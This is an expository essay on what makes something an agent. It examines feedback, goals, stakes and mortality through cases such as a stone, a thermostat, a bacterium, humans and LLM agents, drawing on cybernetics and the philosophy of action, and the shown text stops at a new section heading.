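# What makes something an agent: feedback, goals, stakes and mortality

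## What is being asked when we ask whether something is an agent

An agent is something that acts. A woman crossing a road is an agent, but most people would say that a stone rolling down a hill is not, although both move. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists all use the word but draw its boundary in different places. One old proposal is that an agent is anything that acts, registers the result and adjusts in pursuit of a goal. Others add the requirement that the goal be the system's own, that the system have something to lose, or that its existence be bound to end.

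Seven cases serve to test these proposals:

- A stone rolling down a hill. Gravity and the slope account for everything it does.
- A thermostat, which compares the temperature of a room with a set point (the value it works to maintain) and switches the heating on or off.
- A bacterium swimming away from a noxious chemical.
- An adult human in ordinary health.
- A human who cannot die, and who otherwise resembles the adult human in every respect.
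- A language model answering once. The model is a neural network that engineers have trained to continue text; on its own it takes in one text, puts out another and stops.
- An LLM agent: a language model that a program runs again and again, carrying out the actions the model selects and feeding it the results.

Nearly everyone who believes in agency at all agrees about the adult human. The other six provoke disagreement, and that includes the stone.

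### Acting and being acted on

In the loosest sense of the word, a stone that dents a fence acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* observes that whenever things enter into causal relations, they can be described as acting on each other. The philosopher John Hyman builds a theory on this broad sense. According to *On Action and Integration* (2025), he holds that a substance acts when it causes a change, and he needs a further condition to distinguish human actions. This use of the word is legitimate, but it makes almost everything an agent, so it cannot help us decide whether the thermostat or the bacterium is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* points to a narrower sense by comparing fire with ants. Fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not.

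A narrower contrast, between what a person does and what happens to them, is familiar from everyday life. A man knocked down by a gust of wind acts when he gets up, but not when he falls. Whenever I raise my arm, it also goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what more there is to my raising it than that movement. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, gives a laboratory example in which a magnetic pulse to the brain lifts a hand that its owner might have lifted in greeting. She does not raise her hand in that case, but she is still an agent. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, accordingly distinguishes "agent" as a role, which a person plays only while acting, from "agent" as a kind of being, which a person remains when unconscious.

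We can therefore ask two questions about any system, which Wong calls the problem of action and the problem of agenthood. The problem of action is to say when behaviour is something the system does rather than something that happens to it. The problem of agenthood is to say whether the system can act at all. If it can't, the problem of action doesn't arise, so the problem of agenthood has a kind of priority. Yet philosophers have mostly worked on the problem of action, because they took their examples from healthy adults, whom nobody doubted were agents. We can't assume the same of a thermostat or an LLM agent. Still, we can't completely solve either problem before starting on the other, because to say that a system can act, we need some idea of which parts of its behaviour would be its acts.

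### Three established uses of the word

The standard conception of agency in the philosophy of action comes from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. It holds that an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Anscombe's test for an intentional action was whether the agent could answer the question "Why?" about it. On this view, unintentional actions depend on intentional ones. Suppose a woman comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". A being incapable of intentional action would therefore have no actions at all.

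Davidson added a claim about causes, which turned the conception into what philosophers call the standard theory. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a bottle of cream soda, which Gus sells, and that desire would make equally good sense of the trip. Davidson argued that the haircut is Larry's actual reason because this desire and this belief caused him to go. Later philosophers treated intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires, since a person can want clean teeth, know that a dentist would clean them, and stay at home until she forms the intention to go. On the standard theory, an agent is a being organised so that its beliefs, desires and intentions cause the right movements in the right way.

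Adult humans satisfy that, but a bacterium presumably has no beliefs and so does not. Harry Frankfurt thought the problem arose even for animals much more complex than bacteria. The lecture course *Mind and Reality* sets out his argument as follows. A spider running across its web is doing something, whereas a spider that somebody picks up and moves is not. We find the same contrast in human lives. But spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and if the contrast is the same in humans, intention cannot explain it there either.

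A defender of the standard theory can reasonably deny that the contrast is the same and treat intentional agency as one kind among several. But then the theory no longer answers the general question of what makes something an agent. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) makes the related point that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

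Artificial intelligence uses a much broader definition. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. Mathematically, such an agent's behaviour is a function *f* : *P*\* → *A*, where *P*\* is the set of possible histories of input and *A* is the set of available actions. The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if the current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square, and this rule determines its action for every possible history.

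A thermostat, a bacterium and an LLM agent all meet this definition. So does a language model answering once, since Russell and Norvig count keyboard input as perception and text on a screen as action. But they offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. People who borrow the definition often omit this caveat. Russell and Norvig remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but that one would learn hardly anything about calculators by doing so. Wong complains that AI researchers are careful about whether machines understand but assume that machines act.

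Some computer scientists now want to use the word "agent" more strictly. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue objectives through multi-step planning, and keep an up-to-date representation of the environment. A model that handles each input separately, with no memory, does not meet these requirements, though an LLM agent may.

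Biologists often tie agency to life. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) write that "there is no life without agency," and they regard even an organism's basic life processes as a form of it. A narrower definition in the same tradition counts a system as an agent if it regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself going. *Mind Everywhere*, also written from a biological perspective, extends the word beyond organisms to any system able to promote its goals, and gives cells, persons and social groups as examples.

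The bacterium and the thermostat are both agents under the textbook definition, neither is under the standard theory, and only the bacterium is under the narrower biological definition. Before asking who is right, we need to recognize that these writers used the word "agent" for different purposes.

### What agency is not

Several other properties tend to travel with agency in human beings, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

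Agency is probably most often confused with consciousness. We can describe how a program pursues a high score in a video game without deciding whether it feels anything. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung separates the two partly because consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, and a notion of agency that depended on it would be just as hard to apply. He allows that some forms of agency may turn out to require experience, but that would be a discovery about them, not part of what the word "agency" means.

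The sphex wasp shows that agency is different from intelligence, since it can behave rather stupidly and still be acting. The female drags a paralysed caterpillar to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times.

Something can act without being morally responsible. A dog chasing a stranger is doing something, and may even have reasons for it, but as Ferrero notes, we cannot ask the dog for a justification or hold it to account.

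Being alive is harder to separate from being an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, starts up periodically to check for dust and switches itself off when the floor is clean. They see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent, and contrast it with a speck of dust that draughts blow around the same room, perhaps along a similar path. Anyone who ties agency to life will reject the example, but they need an argument for doing so, because "It is not alive, so it is not an agent" is a claim about the world that a dictionary cannot settle.

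### What a test case can show

A condition is necessary for agency if nothing can be an agent without it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is an agent. Being a parent is necessary for being a mother but not sufficient, since fathers are parents too. Being a female parent is both necessary and sufficient. Most of the dispute about feedback, goals, stakes and death is about whether they are necessary for agency. A philosopher can hold that an agent must have something to lose without holding that everything with something to lose is an agent.

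We can refute the claim that a condition is necessary for agency by finding an agent that lacks it, as Frankfurt did with the spider. We can refute the claim that a condition is sufficient by finding something that meets it but is not an agent, or not an action. Davidson supplied the best-known case of this second kind against his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused exactly the movement they would justify, but the loosening was not an action of his. The standard theory therefore requires that desire and belief cause the movement "in the right way", a phrase philosophers have been trying to spell out ever since. Some proposals appeal to feedback. A climber who let go deliberately would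 have moved his fingers differently on finding the rope sticky, whereas a spasm of nerves makes no such correction.

The climber works as a counterexample because almost nobody thinks he acted. A case proves little when its verdict is less secure than the definition it is supposed to test, as with the thermostat. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to the intuition that a thermostat merely reacts and is no true agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a theory, arguing that the device compares a temperature with its set point but never appraises what matters. But someone who thinks feedback is sufficient for agency can accept the thermostat as a very poor kind of agent, and treat everyone else's reluctance to call it one as a fact about how people talk.

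A case is also unhelpful if it lacks too many of the proposed conditions at once. Even if everyone agreed that a language model answering once is not an agent, that would not support any one condition over the others, because the model gets no feedback on the effects of its answer and it is at least doubtful whether it has goals or anything to lose. It is more useful to compare two cases that differ mainly in one condition. If the same model runs inside a program that returns the results of its actions, the obvious change is the feedback. The adult human and the human who cannot die differ, by stipulation, only in mortality.

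The undying human is imaginary, but we can still use it to test the claim that an agent *must* be mortal, because that claim covers possible agents as well as actual ones. For the same reason, the fact that every agent anyone has met so far will die does not show that agents must be mortal.

### Agency in several dimensions

Perhaps it is a mistake to demand a yes-or-no answer. Dung proposes describing each system by its positions on five dimensions, which together form its agency profile.

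| Dimension | What it measures | Examples at the minimal level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming at certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance; at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes | All living beings; a chess engine |
| Autonomy | Starting to behave without anyone's prompting; at a higher level, learning instead of relying on what the designer put in | All animals; a game-playing program that learns from rewards |
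| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's mediation | All animals; goal-directed robots |
| Planning | Having learned that one outcome is useful for reaching another; at a higher level, making long-term plans | Scrub jays; programs that learn from rewards |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, which may require the ability to reflect on them | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

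Systems cannot always be ranked by their profiles. Strictly speaking, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores high on four dimensions but very low on efficacy. A language model with no added tools is goal-directed in the minimal sense, since the best way to predict its behavior is to assume that its goal is to predict text accurately. But it waits for a prompt and can only produce text for others to act on, so Dung concludes that it lacks autonomy and efficacy, both of which bacteria have.

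Dung still asks one yes-or-no question, whether a system is at least minimally goal-directed. A system that isn't scores zero on every dimension and is not an agent. A robot that picks its movements at random would fail this test even though it depends on nobody. A pocket calculator also fails, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state.

Chai and Railton offer a similar scheme with seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Neither list includes having something to lose. One could add stakes as a further dimension, on which a bacterium would score and a chess engine would not. A system without stakes would then be less of an agent in that one respect. More radically, stakes might be part of the entry condition, so that a system with nothing to lose has no goals at all, however purposeful it looks.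 *Naturalizing relevance realization* takes this position. It traces motivation to an organism's fragility and mortality, and concludes that a system that can neither perish nor be damaged has no reason to act. Dung's view rules this out, because he holds that a system has a goal whenever attributing one is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling what it does. Replacing a definition with a set of dimensions therefore does not settle whether a system needs stakes to have goals.

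### The four candidate conditions

Each of the following is a proposal about what an agent must have, and a person may accept one and reject the next.

1. **Feedback.** The effects of what the system does must return to it and alter what it does next.
2. **Goals.** The system must pursue some state of affairs, and on the stronger version the goal must be its own and not merely one that a designer gave it or an observer reads into it.
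3. **Stakes.** The system itself must stand to gain or lose by what it does.
4. **Finite existence.** The system's existence must be certain to end. Being able to die is not enough: a person who never aged, and who might or might not one day fall off a cliff, would be vulnerable without meeting this condition.

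## Action guided by feedback

The proposal that an agent is whatever acts, registers the result and adjusts took its modern form during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay argued that certain machines have purposes, in a sense that an engineer can specify, and that the same analysis applies to living organisms. It defines purpose but doesn't define an agent. To get a definition of an agent from it, we have to add that acting is behaving purposefully in the essay's sense.

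### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour broadly, as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and divided it four times.

| Kind of behaviour | What distinguishes it | Example | Example without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The object supplies the energy for its own response | A torpedo under power | A thrown stone |
| Purposeful | We can interpret it as directed to a final condition | A torpedo that seeks its target | A roulette wheel |
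| Guided by feedback | Signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is under way | An amoeba following a source | A snake striking at a frog |
| Predictive | The object heads for where the goal is going to be | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow denied that every machine is purposeful. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose too, but its owner can also fire it at random. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because the goal of reaching the target is built into the way it works.

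The torpedo differs because it uses negative feedback. The size of the gap between its position and its target's controls what it does next, and the correction reduces the gap. Positive feedback increases a deviation, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. The essay restricts the word "teleological", which traditionally means "explained by an end or purpose", to behaviour under negative feedback. This removed an old objection to purposes in science, that they require a future event to cause a present one. The torpedo turns because of the signal reaching it now, whether or not it ever hits its target.

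Action guided by feedback can still fail. If a light-seeking machine overshoots its target badly, the stronger signal from the other side turns it back too hard, and it may swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

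### One loop, step by step

A thermostat set to 20 °C shows the arrangement in its simplest form.

1. **Act.** The heater is on or off, and the room warms or cools.
2. **Sense.** A thermometer in the room registers the temperature.
3. **Compare.** The device takes the difference between the reading and the set point. This difference is the error.
4. **Adjust.** If the room is too cold the heater goes on, and if it is too warm the heater goes off. Either way the next reading will be different.

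Suppose that the room loses heat at (*T* − *T*_out)/10 °C per hour, where *T* is the temperature inside and *T*_out the temperature outside, and that the heater adds 3 °C per hour while it is on. If the heater runs for a fraction *d* of the time, it adds 3*d* °C per hour on average. The room stops drifting when gain equals loss, that is, when 3*d* = (*T* − *T*_out)/10, so it settles at

*T* = *T*_out + 30*d*.

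When it is 5 °C outside, a timer that runs the heater for half of every hour holds the room at 5 + 15 = 20 °C. A thermostat also holds it at about 20 °C and runs the heater about half the time. If the temperature outside drops to −5 °C, the timer still runs the heater half the time, so its room cools to about 14 °C after ten hours and eventually settles near 10 °C. The thermostat keeps its room near 20 °C by running the heater for 25/30, or about 83%, of the time. If it switches the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, the heater runs for roughly two hours and then stays off for about 24 minutes.

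A third device has its only thermometer outside the house. It reads *T*_out and runs the heater for a fraction (20 − *T*_out)/30 of the time. The table gives the temperature at which each room settles.

| Conditions | Timer | Outdoor sensor | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C outside | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| −5 °C outside | 10 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| 5 °C outside, worn heater adding only 2 °C per hour | 15 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C |
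| −20 °C outside | −5 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C |

The outdoor sensor copes with the weather as well as the thermostat does, but it has no feedback, because it can't detect the heater's effect on the room. When the heater is worn, only the thermostat responds to the result, by heating 75% of the time instead of 50%. So a device can sense without having feedback, and can even hold a target against some disturbances, provided that its designer foresaw them. The last row shows a limit on the thermostat, since even continuous heating can't keep the room at 20 °C when it is below −10 °C outside.

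Nobody could distinguish the three devices by their rooms' average temperatures on the mild day. The devices differ in what would happen if conditions changed.

### Ashby's second loop

A thermostat corrects a room's temperature but can't correct its own faults. If an electrician wires it backwards, so that it heats when the room is above 20 °C and stops when the room is below, the feedback loop remains but the feedback becomes positive. When it is 5 °C outside, a room that starts slightly too warm then heats up towards 35 °C, and one that starts slightly too cool drops towards 5 °C.

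The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a way round this in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He used the term essential variables for quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits if an animal is to survive. An ordinary loop connects the animal with its surroundings. A second loop acts only when an essential variable goes outside its limits. It then changes the controller itself, meaning the rule by which input determines output, and keeps changing it until the essential variables stay within their limits. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Our miswired thermostat would become a simple example if we added a switch that reversed the wires whenever the room went below 15 °C or above 25 °C.

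Ashby's own example was a kitten meeting a fire. At first it may walk almost into the flames or dab at them, but later it settles at a distance where it is comfortably warm. He also built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the principle. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing away from a central position. If a magnet swung too far, its unit switched to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. The four units allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of settings, and the machine moved through them until it reached one that let all the magnets settle near the centre.

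Ashby's homeostat changes its rule when the rule fails, which partly answers the objection that a feedback device merely follows a fixed rule. But Ashby set the limits for its magnets, whereas an animal's limits depend on what would kill it. Philosophers who think an agent must have something to lose will consider this difference important.

### Is a feedback loop enough?

If negative feedback were sufficient for agency, a toilet cistern would be an agent. Gary Cziko's chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* describes how, when the water level in a cistern falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. James Watt's governor of 1788 regulates the speed of a steam engine in a similar way. Two metal balls spin around a shaft that the engine drives. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam, and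 when it slows, they drop and let more steam in. The bacterium also has a feedback loop, because it detects changes in the concentration of the noxious chemical as it swims and turns more often when the concentration rises.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, a 1950 reply to a critic, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car chasing a man along a road to run him down. They asked what difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if suitable mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. It would probably make no difference to the analysis of the steering. But a human driver has presumably also decided to run the man down, and could decide to stop. The challenge is therefore effective against the view that only a mind can steer towards a target, but less so against the view that an agent needs goals of its own.

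Critics have also looked for simple physical systems that meet the definition by accident. A pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind swings back to its lowest point, and a ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, treats it as obvious that a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and that a pendulum returning to rest is not. Tugby, in *Teleology*, describes two ways of excluding the pendulum. The first is to require a feedback mechanism, with something that detects a variable and something that acts on it. The second is the philosopher Ernest Nagel's more formal condition that the states of the relevant parts must be able to vary independently. If we disconnect Watt's governor from the engine, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the governor's balls, because the linkage is what coordinates them. For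 the ball in the bowl, the laws of motion fix the displacing and restoring forces together, so the two cannot be disconnected.

Tugby wonders whether it was wise to exclude these cases. Nagel held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on the range of disturbances a system can compensate for, so he could have accepted the ball as goal-directed to a very low degree. A defender of feedback can treat thermostats and governors the same way.

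The pupil of the eye is a harder case. It widens in dim light, letting in more light, and narrows in bright light, which is negative feedback. This happens inside an undoubted agent, yet I do not do anything when my pupils widen. Harry Frankfurt used this example in *The Problem of Action* (1978). As Carter explains, Frankfurt calls a movement purposive when its course adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, but he counts it as an action only if the agent guides it. The widening of the pupil is purposive but is not an action, because it is guided by a mechanism in the person rather than by the person.

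Almost everyone agrees that the pupil's response to light is not an action by the person, so this example is more persuasive than the thermostat, about which people disagree. It shows that a feedback loop inside an agent is not sufficient for an action by that agent. A defender of the feedback view can answer that the loop controlling the pupil is a tiny agent in its own right. But they must still explain what makes only some of the loops inside me mine, and the idea of feedback does not explain that.

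### Darts, blind plans and a coasting car

Whether feedback is necessary is a separate question. A dart thrower cannot change the dart's path once it has left her hand. She has still thrown it at the board, and that would be true even if the lights had gone out at once and she had never learned where it landed.

Rosenblueth and colleagues discuss a similar case from nature. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes could hardly reach its muscles in time to change the movement. They classify the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. These statements look inconsistent, though their explanation that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" might reconcile them. The snake has to locate the frog before it strikes, even though it can't correct the strike once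 it has begun. But locating the frog is like reading the outdoor thermometer. It provides information about the target and none about the effects of the strike. If that is enough, the condition no longer requires feedback in the strict sense.

The case extends from one movement to a whole plan. In the forum post *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint imagines a car that has to follow a precisely known route between two precisely known places. An engineer could program every turn in advance, and this would work as long as nothing unexpected was on the road. With other vehicles about, the car has to adjust to what its sensors detect. Flint concludes that an agent seems to be a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that the larger system it belongs to evolves towards a target configuration in a wide variety of environments.

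Flint notes that a thermostat's rule runs in one direction only, from a temperature reading to a switch. The feedback comes through the room, because the switch affects the room's temperature and so the next reading. We can only tell whether there is feedback by looking at how a device is connected to its surroundings, which will matter when we ask where feedback enters a language model. Flint also describes a more elaborate car that simulates many possible plans, searches for a good one, carries it out for a few seconds and then searches again. He treats the search as a second feedback loop, in which a draft plan moves towards a workable one. Ashby's second loop changes the controller after something has gone wrong in the world, whereas this one can reject a bad plan before the car carries it out. One complication is that the simulated traffic has to respond to the plan that the simulation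 is helping to choose.

Flint does not think that agents have to run an internal search. As far as anyone knows, a tree doesn't run one, but it grows less where something blocks the light, replaces lost limbs and redirects its roots when the water moves. He warns against dismissing trees as unsophisticated, since nobody can yet build a machine as robust.

His argument explains well why we should expect agents to have feedback. Without it, reaching a target across many environments is hard unless a designer has anticipated them all. But this doesn't show that the preprogrammed car is not an agent on the one occasion when its plan works. Someone could say that it acts then, but would act badly anywhere else. The case of a person carrying out a plan blind seems to support this description. Suppose a woman in a pitch-dark cellar walks six steps forward and four to the left, to where she remembers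 the fuse box. She gets no information about whether she is nearing it, but each step is an action, and so is the whole walk. She does get some other feedback, since she feels the floor, keeps her balance, and would stop if she hit a wall.

Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, and may never touch the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt holds that he is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so fairly effectively. A passenger asleep in the back seat is not guiding it. On this view, guidance can exist without any correction. Similarly, if the weather kept the room at exactly 20 °C all day, the thermostat would never turn on the heater, but it would still be in control of the temperature in a way that a disconnected one would not.

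### Used, available or learned

We can now distinguish three versions of the claim that agency requires feedback.

The strictest version says that every action must use feedback while it is happening. The dart and the coasting car are counterexamples, at least if we count the dart's flight and the car's motion as part of what the person does. Counting only the movement of the thrower's arm as the action doesn't avoid the problem, because people deliberately make some movements that, like the snake's strike, end before any correction can arrive.

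A weaker version requires only that feedback be available, so that the agent would correct its course if something went wrong. The driver meets this requirement, but the dart thrower meets it only if we include her ability to see where the first dart went and aim the second one differently. This version also depends on what "available" means. Suppose a driving instructor with a second set of controls would instantly cancel any attempt to steer. The driver doesn't know this, makes no attempt, and coasts down the hill exactly as before. He can no longer intervene effectively, so by Frankfurt's standard he isn't guiding the car.

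The problem is especially awkward for Frankfurt, who had argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for what he does even if somebody standing by would have prevented him from doing anything else. Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with the guidance account, because it works only if the account is wrong about what action is. A defender of the availability version might reply that the instructor blocks the driver's capacity without removing it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a comparable case from physics. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, and it keeps that disposition even when boron rods are in place to absorb the radiation. The driver likewise keeps his eyes, his hands and his readiness to use them.

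The weakest version requires only that feedback has shaped the agent at some earlier time. The dart thrower meets this requirement because she learned to throw by watching where her darts landed. So does almost everything else, including the timer, if an engineer arrived at "half the time" by trying different settings and measuring the room. Requiring the system itself to have done the learning would exclude the timer. But it would also exclude an exact duplicate of the dart thrower that came into existence by chance a moment ago. The duplicate would see, aim and correct its aim as she does, and it seems odd to deny that it could act just because it has no past. Tugby points out that Nagel and the other theorists in this tradition treat goal-directedness as a property that a system has now, whatever its history.

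The availability version fits the cases best of the three. It makes feedback a condition for being an agent, in Wong's sense of agenthood, and leaves open what makes a particular piece of behaviour an action.

### Goals that nobody reaches

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised the 1943 essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in their reply that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper.

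Taylor's most damaging point came in a rejoinder later that year. The 1943 essay defines a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event. But a chemist might spend years looking for an element that does not exist. She could never be correlated with it or receive a signal from it, yet her search is as purposeful as any. Taylor himself held that purposive behaviour involves a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to get it, which allows for the chemist's search because a person can desire something that does not exist.

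Israel Scheffler developed the objection in 1959 and again in a 1963 book. He described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. We can't infer the cat's goal from the outcome, because there isn't one, and the crouching would fit other goals equally well. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

An obvious reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Rosenblueth and Wiener had already suggested something similar, that we find out a system's goal by putting it in different situations and watching how it adjusts. But Scheffler observed that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, though it was not crouching there for cream. Tugby adds the opposite problem. Suppose that the cat's owner would have offered it salmon just as the mouse came out. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, even though it had been waiting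 for one. We could rule out such distractions by adding "provided that nothing interferes with the goal", but this uses the notion of a goal to explain what a goal is.

A second reply appeals to what happens inside the system. William Powers, a control theorist, argues in *Analysis of Purposive Systems* that a natural control system can be organised only around the effects of its actions on its own inputs, because those inputs contain every consequence that could matter to it. On this view, a thermostat controls the reading of its thermometer, so if we hold a candle under the thermometer, the heater stays off and the room goes cold. This makes it much less mysterious how a system can pursue a target that does not exist. The chemist can compare each sample with a description of the element and carry on when they fail to match, even if the element does not exist.

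The philosopher Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that the system must contain a representation of its goal, and that this representation determines what the goal is, even if the system never attains it. In a thermostat, the position of the dial would be that representation. The coldest row of the table shows the idea's appeal. With −20 °C outside, the thermostat's heater runs continuously and the room settles at 10 °C, just as the timer's room did at −5 °C. The temperature doesn't indicate that either device is failing. But only the thermostat contains a setting of 20 °C and a mechanism that registers a ten-degree error.

 

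The reply works less well for the cat, because nobody has found anything like a dial in it. Critics such as Andrew Woodfield doubt that it works even for the thermostat, because talk of representation in such a simple device may be only a metaphor borrowed from the way we describe minds. The dial's position does affect when the heater switches on, whether or not anyone is watching. Whether that is enough for the thermostat to really have a goal depends on what it means to have a goal.

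## Having a goal and being described as having one

Someone who says "The thermostat wants 20 °C" may be stating a fact about the device or using a convenient figure of speech, like a gardener who says that roses love clay. If the thermostat really wants something, everyone in the house could be wrong about what it wants, whereas a figure of speech can at worst be unhelpful.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

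John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it could be literally correct to say that a machine has beliefs and goals. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above its setting and on one degree below it. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

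McCarthy called an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that we can understand a simple thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people. But he also described a case in which this way of talking helped. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from turning off the flow of hot water.

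McCarthy didn't ascribe beliefs to everything. When two ascriptions accounted for a machine's behaviour equally well, he preferred the one with fewer beliefs, and a stone that never changes or does anything needs none. He also didn't think complexity was what mattered, since he found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars even though they are complex.

In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle mocks this as his all-time favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers. But McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy suggests a better objection. If I tell you that my aunt wants her room at 20 °C, you can expect her to shut the window, light a fire if the heater breaks, and complain if the landlord does nothing. If I say the same of her thermostat, you can't expect any of this, so you learn much less.

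McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so he refused in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". That is reasonable when the qualities are separable, but wanting something may not be separable from being ready to pursue it in more than one way.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it is designed to do, which is how we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without looking inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those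 beliefs.

This strategy works on people almost all the time. It also works on chess computers and clams. Dennett mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground.

According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. The worry is that everything will qualify. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The stone rolling down a hill also fails to qualify, because saying that it wants to reach the bottom adds nothing to what we know from the slope.

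The thermostat does only slightly better. We might grant it half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold and that the boiler is off, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. This is also a problem for the idea that the dial determines the thermostat's goal, because the position that means 20 °C in a living room would mean a certain depth of water in a tank.

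Dennett imagines improving a thermostat step by step. We give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more we add, the harder it becomes to use the device for anything except heating a room. There is no single point at which it starts to represent the world. On this view, "It wants 20 °C" is true of an ordinary thermostat only in a very minimal sense, and whether its goal is 20 °C or something else depends largely on what we have connected it to.

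*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a firmer distinction between thermostats and animals. An animal looks for food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. The common factor is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. One mechanical explanation covers all of a thermostat's behaviour, so we don't need to say the thermostat wants anything to explain what the cases have in common.

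McCarthy's partial answer is that the same beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats with different mechanisms, such as a metal strip that bends or an electronic sensor. But the description "it turns the heater on when the room is cold" also fits both thermostats, and it doesn't mention beliefs.

### Patterns that an observer can miss

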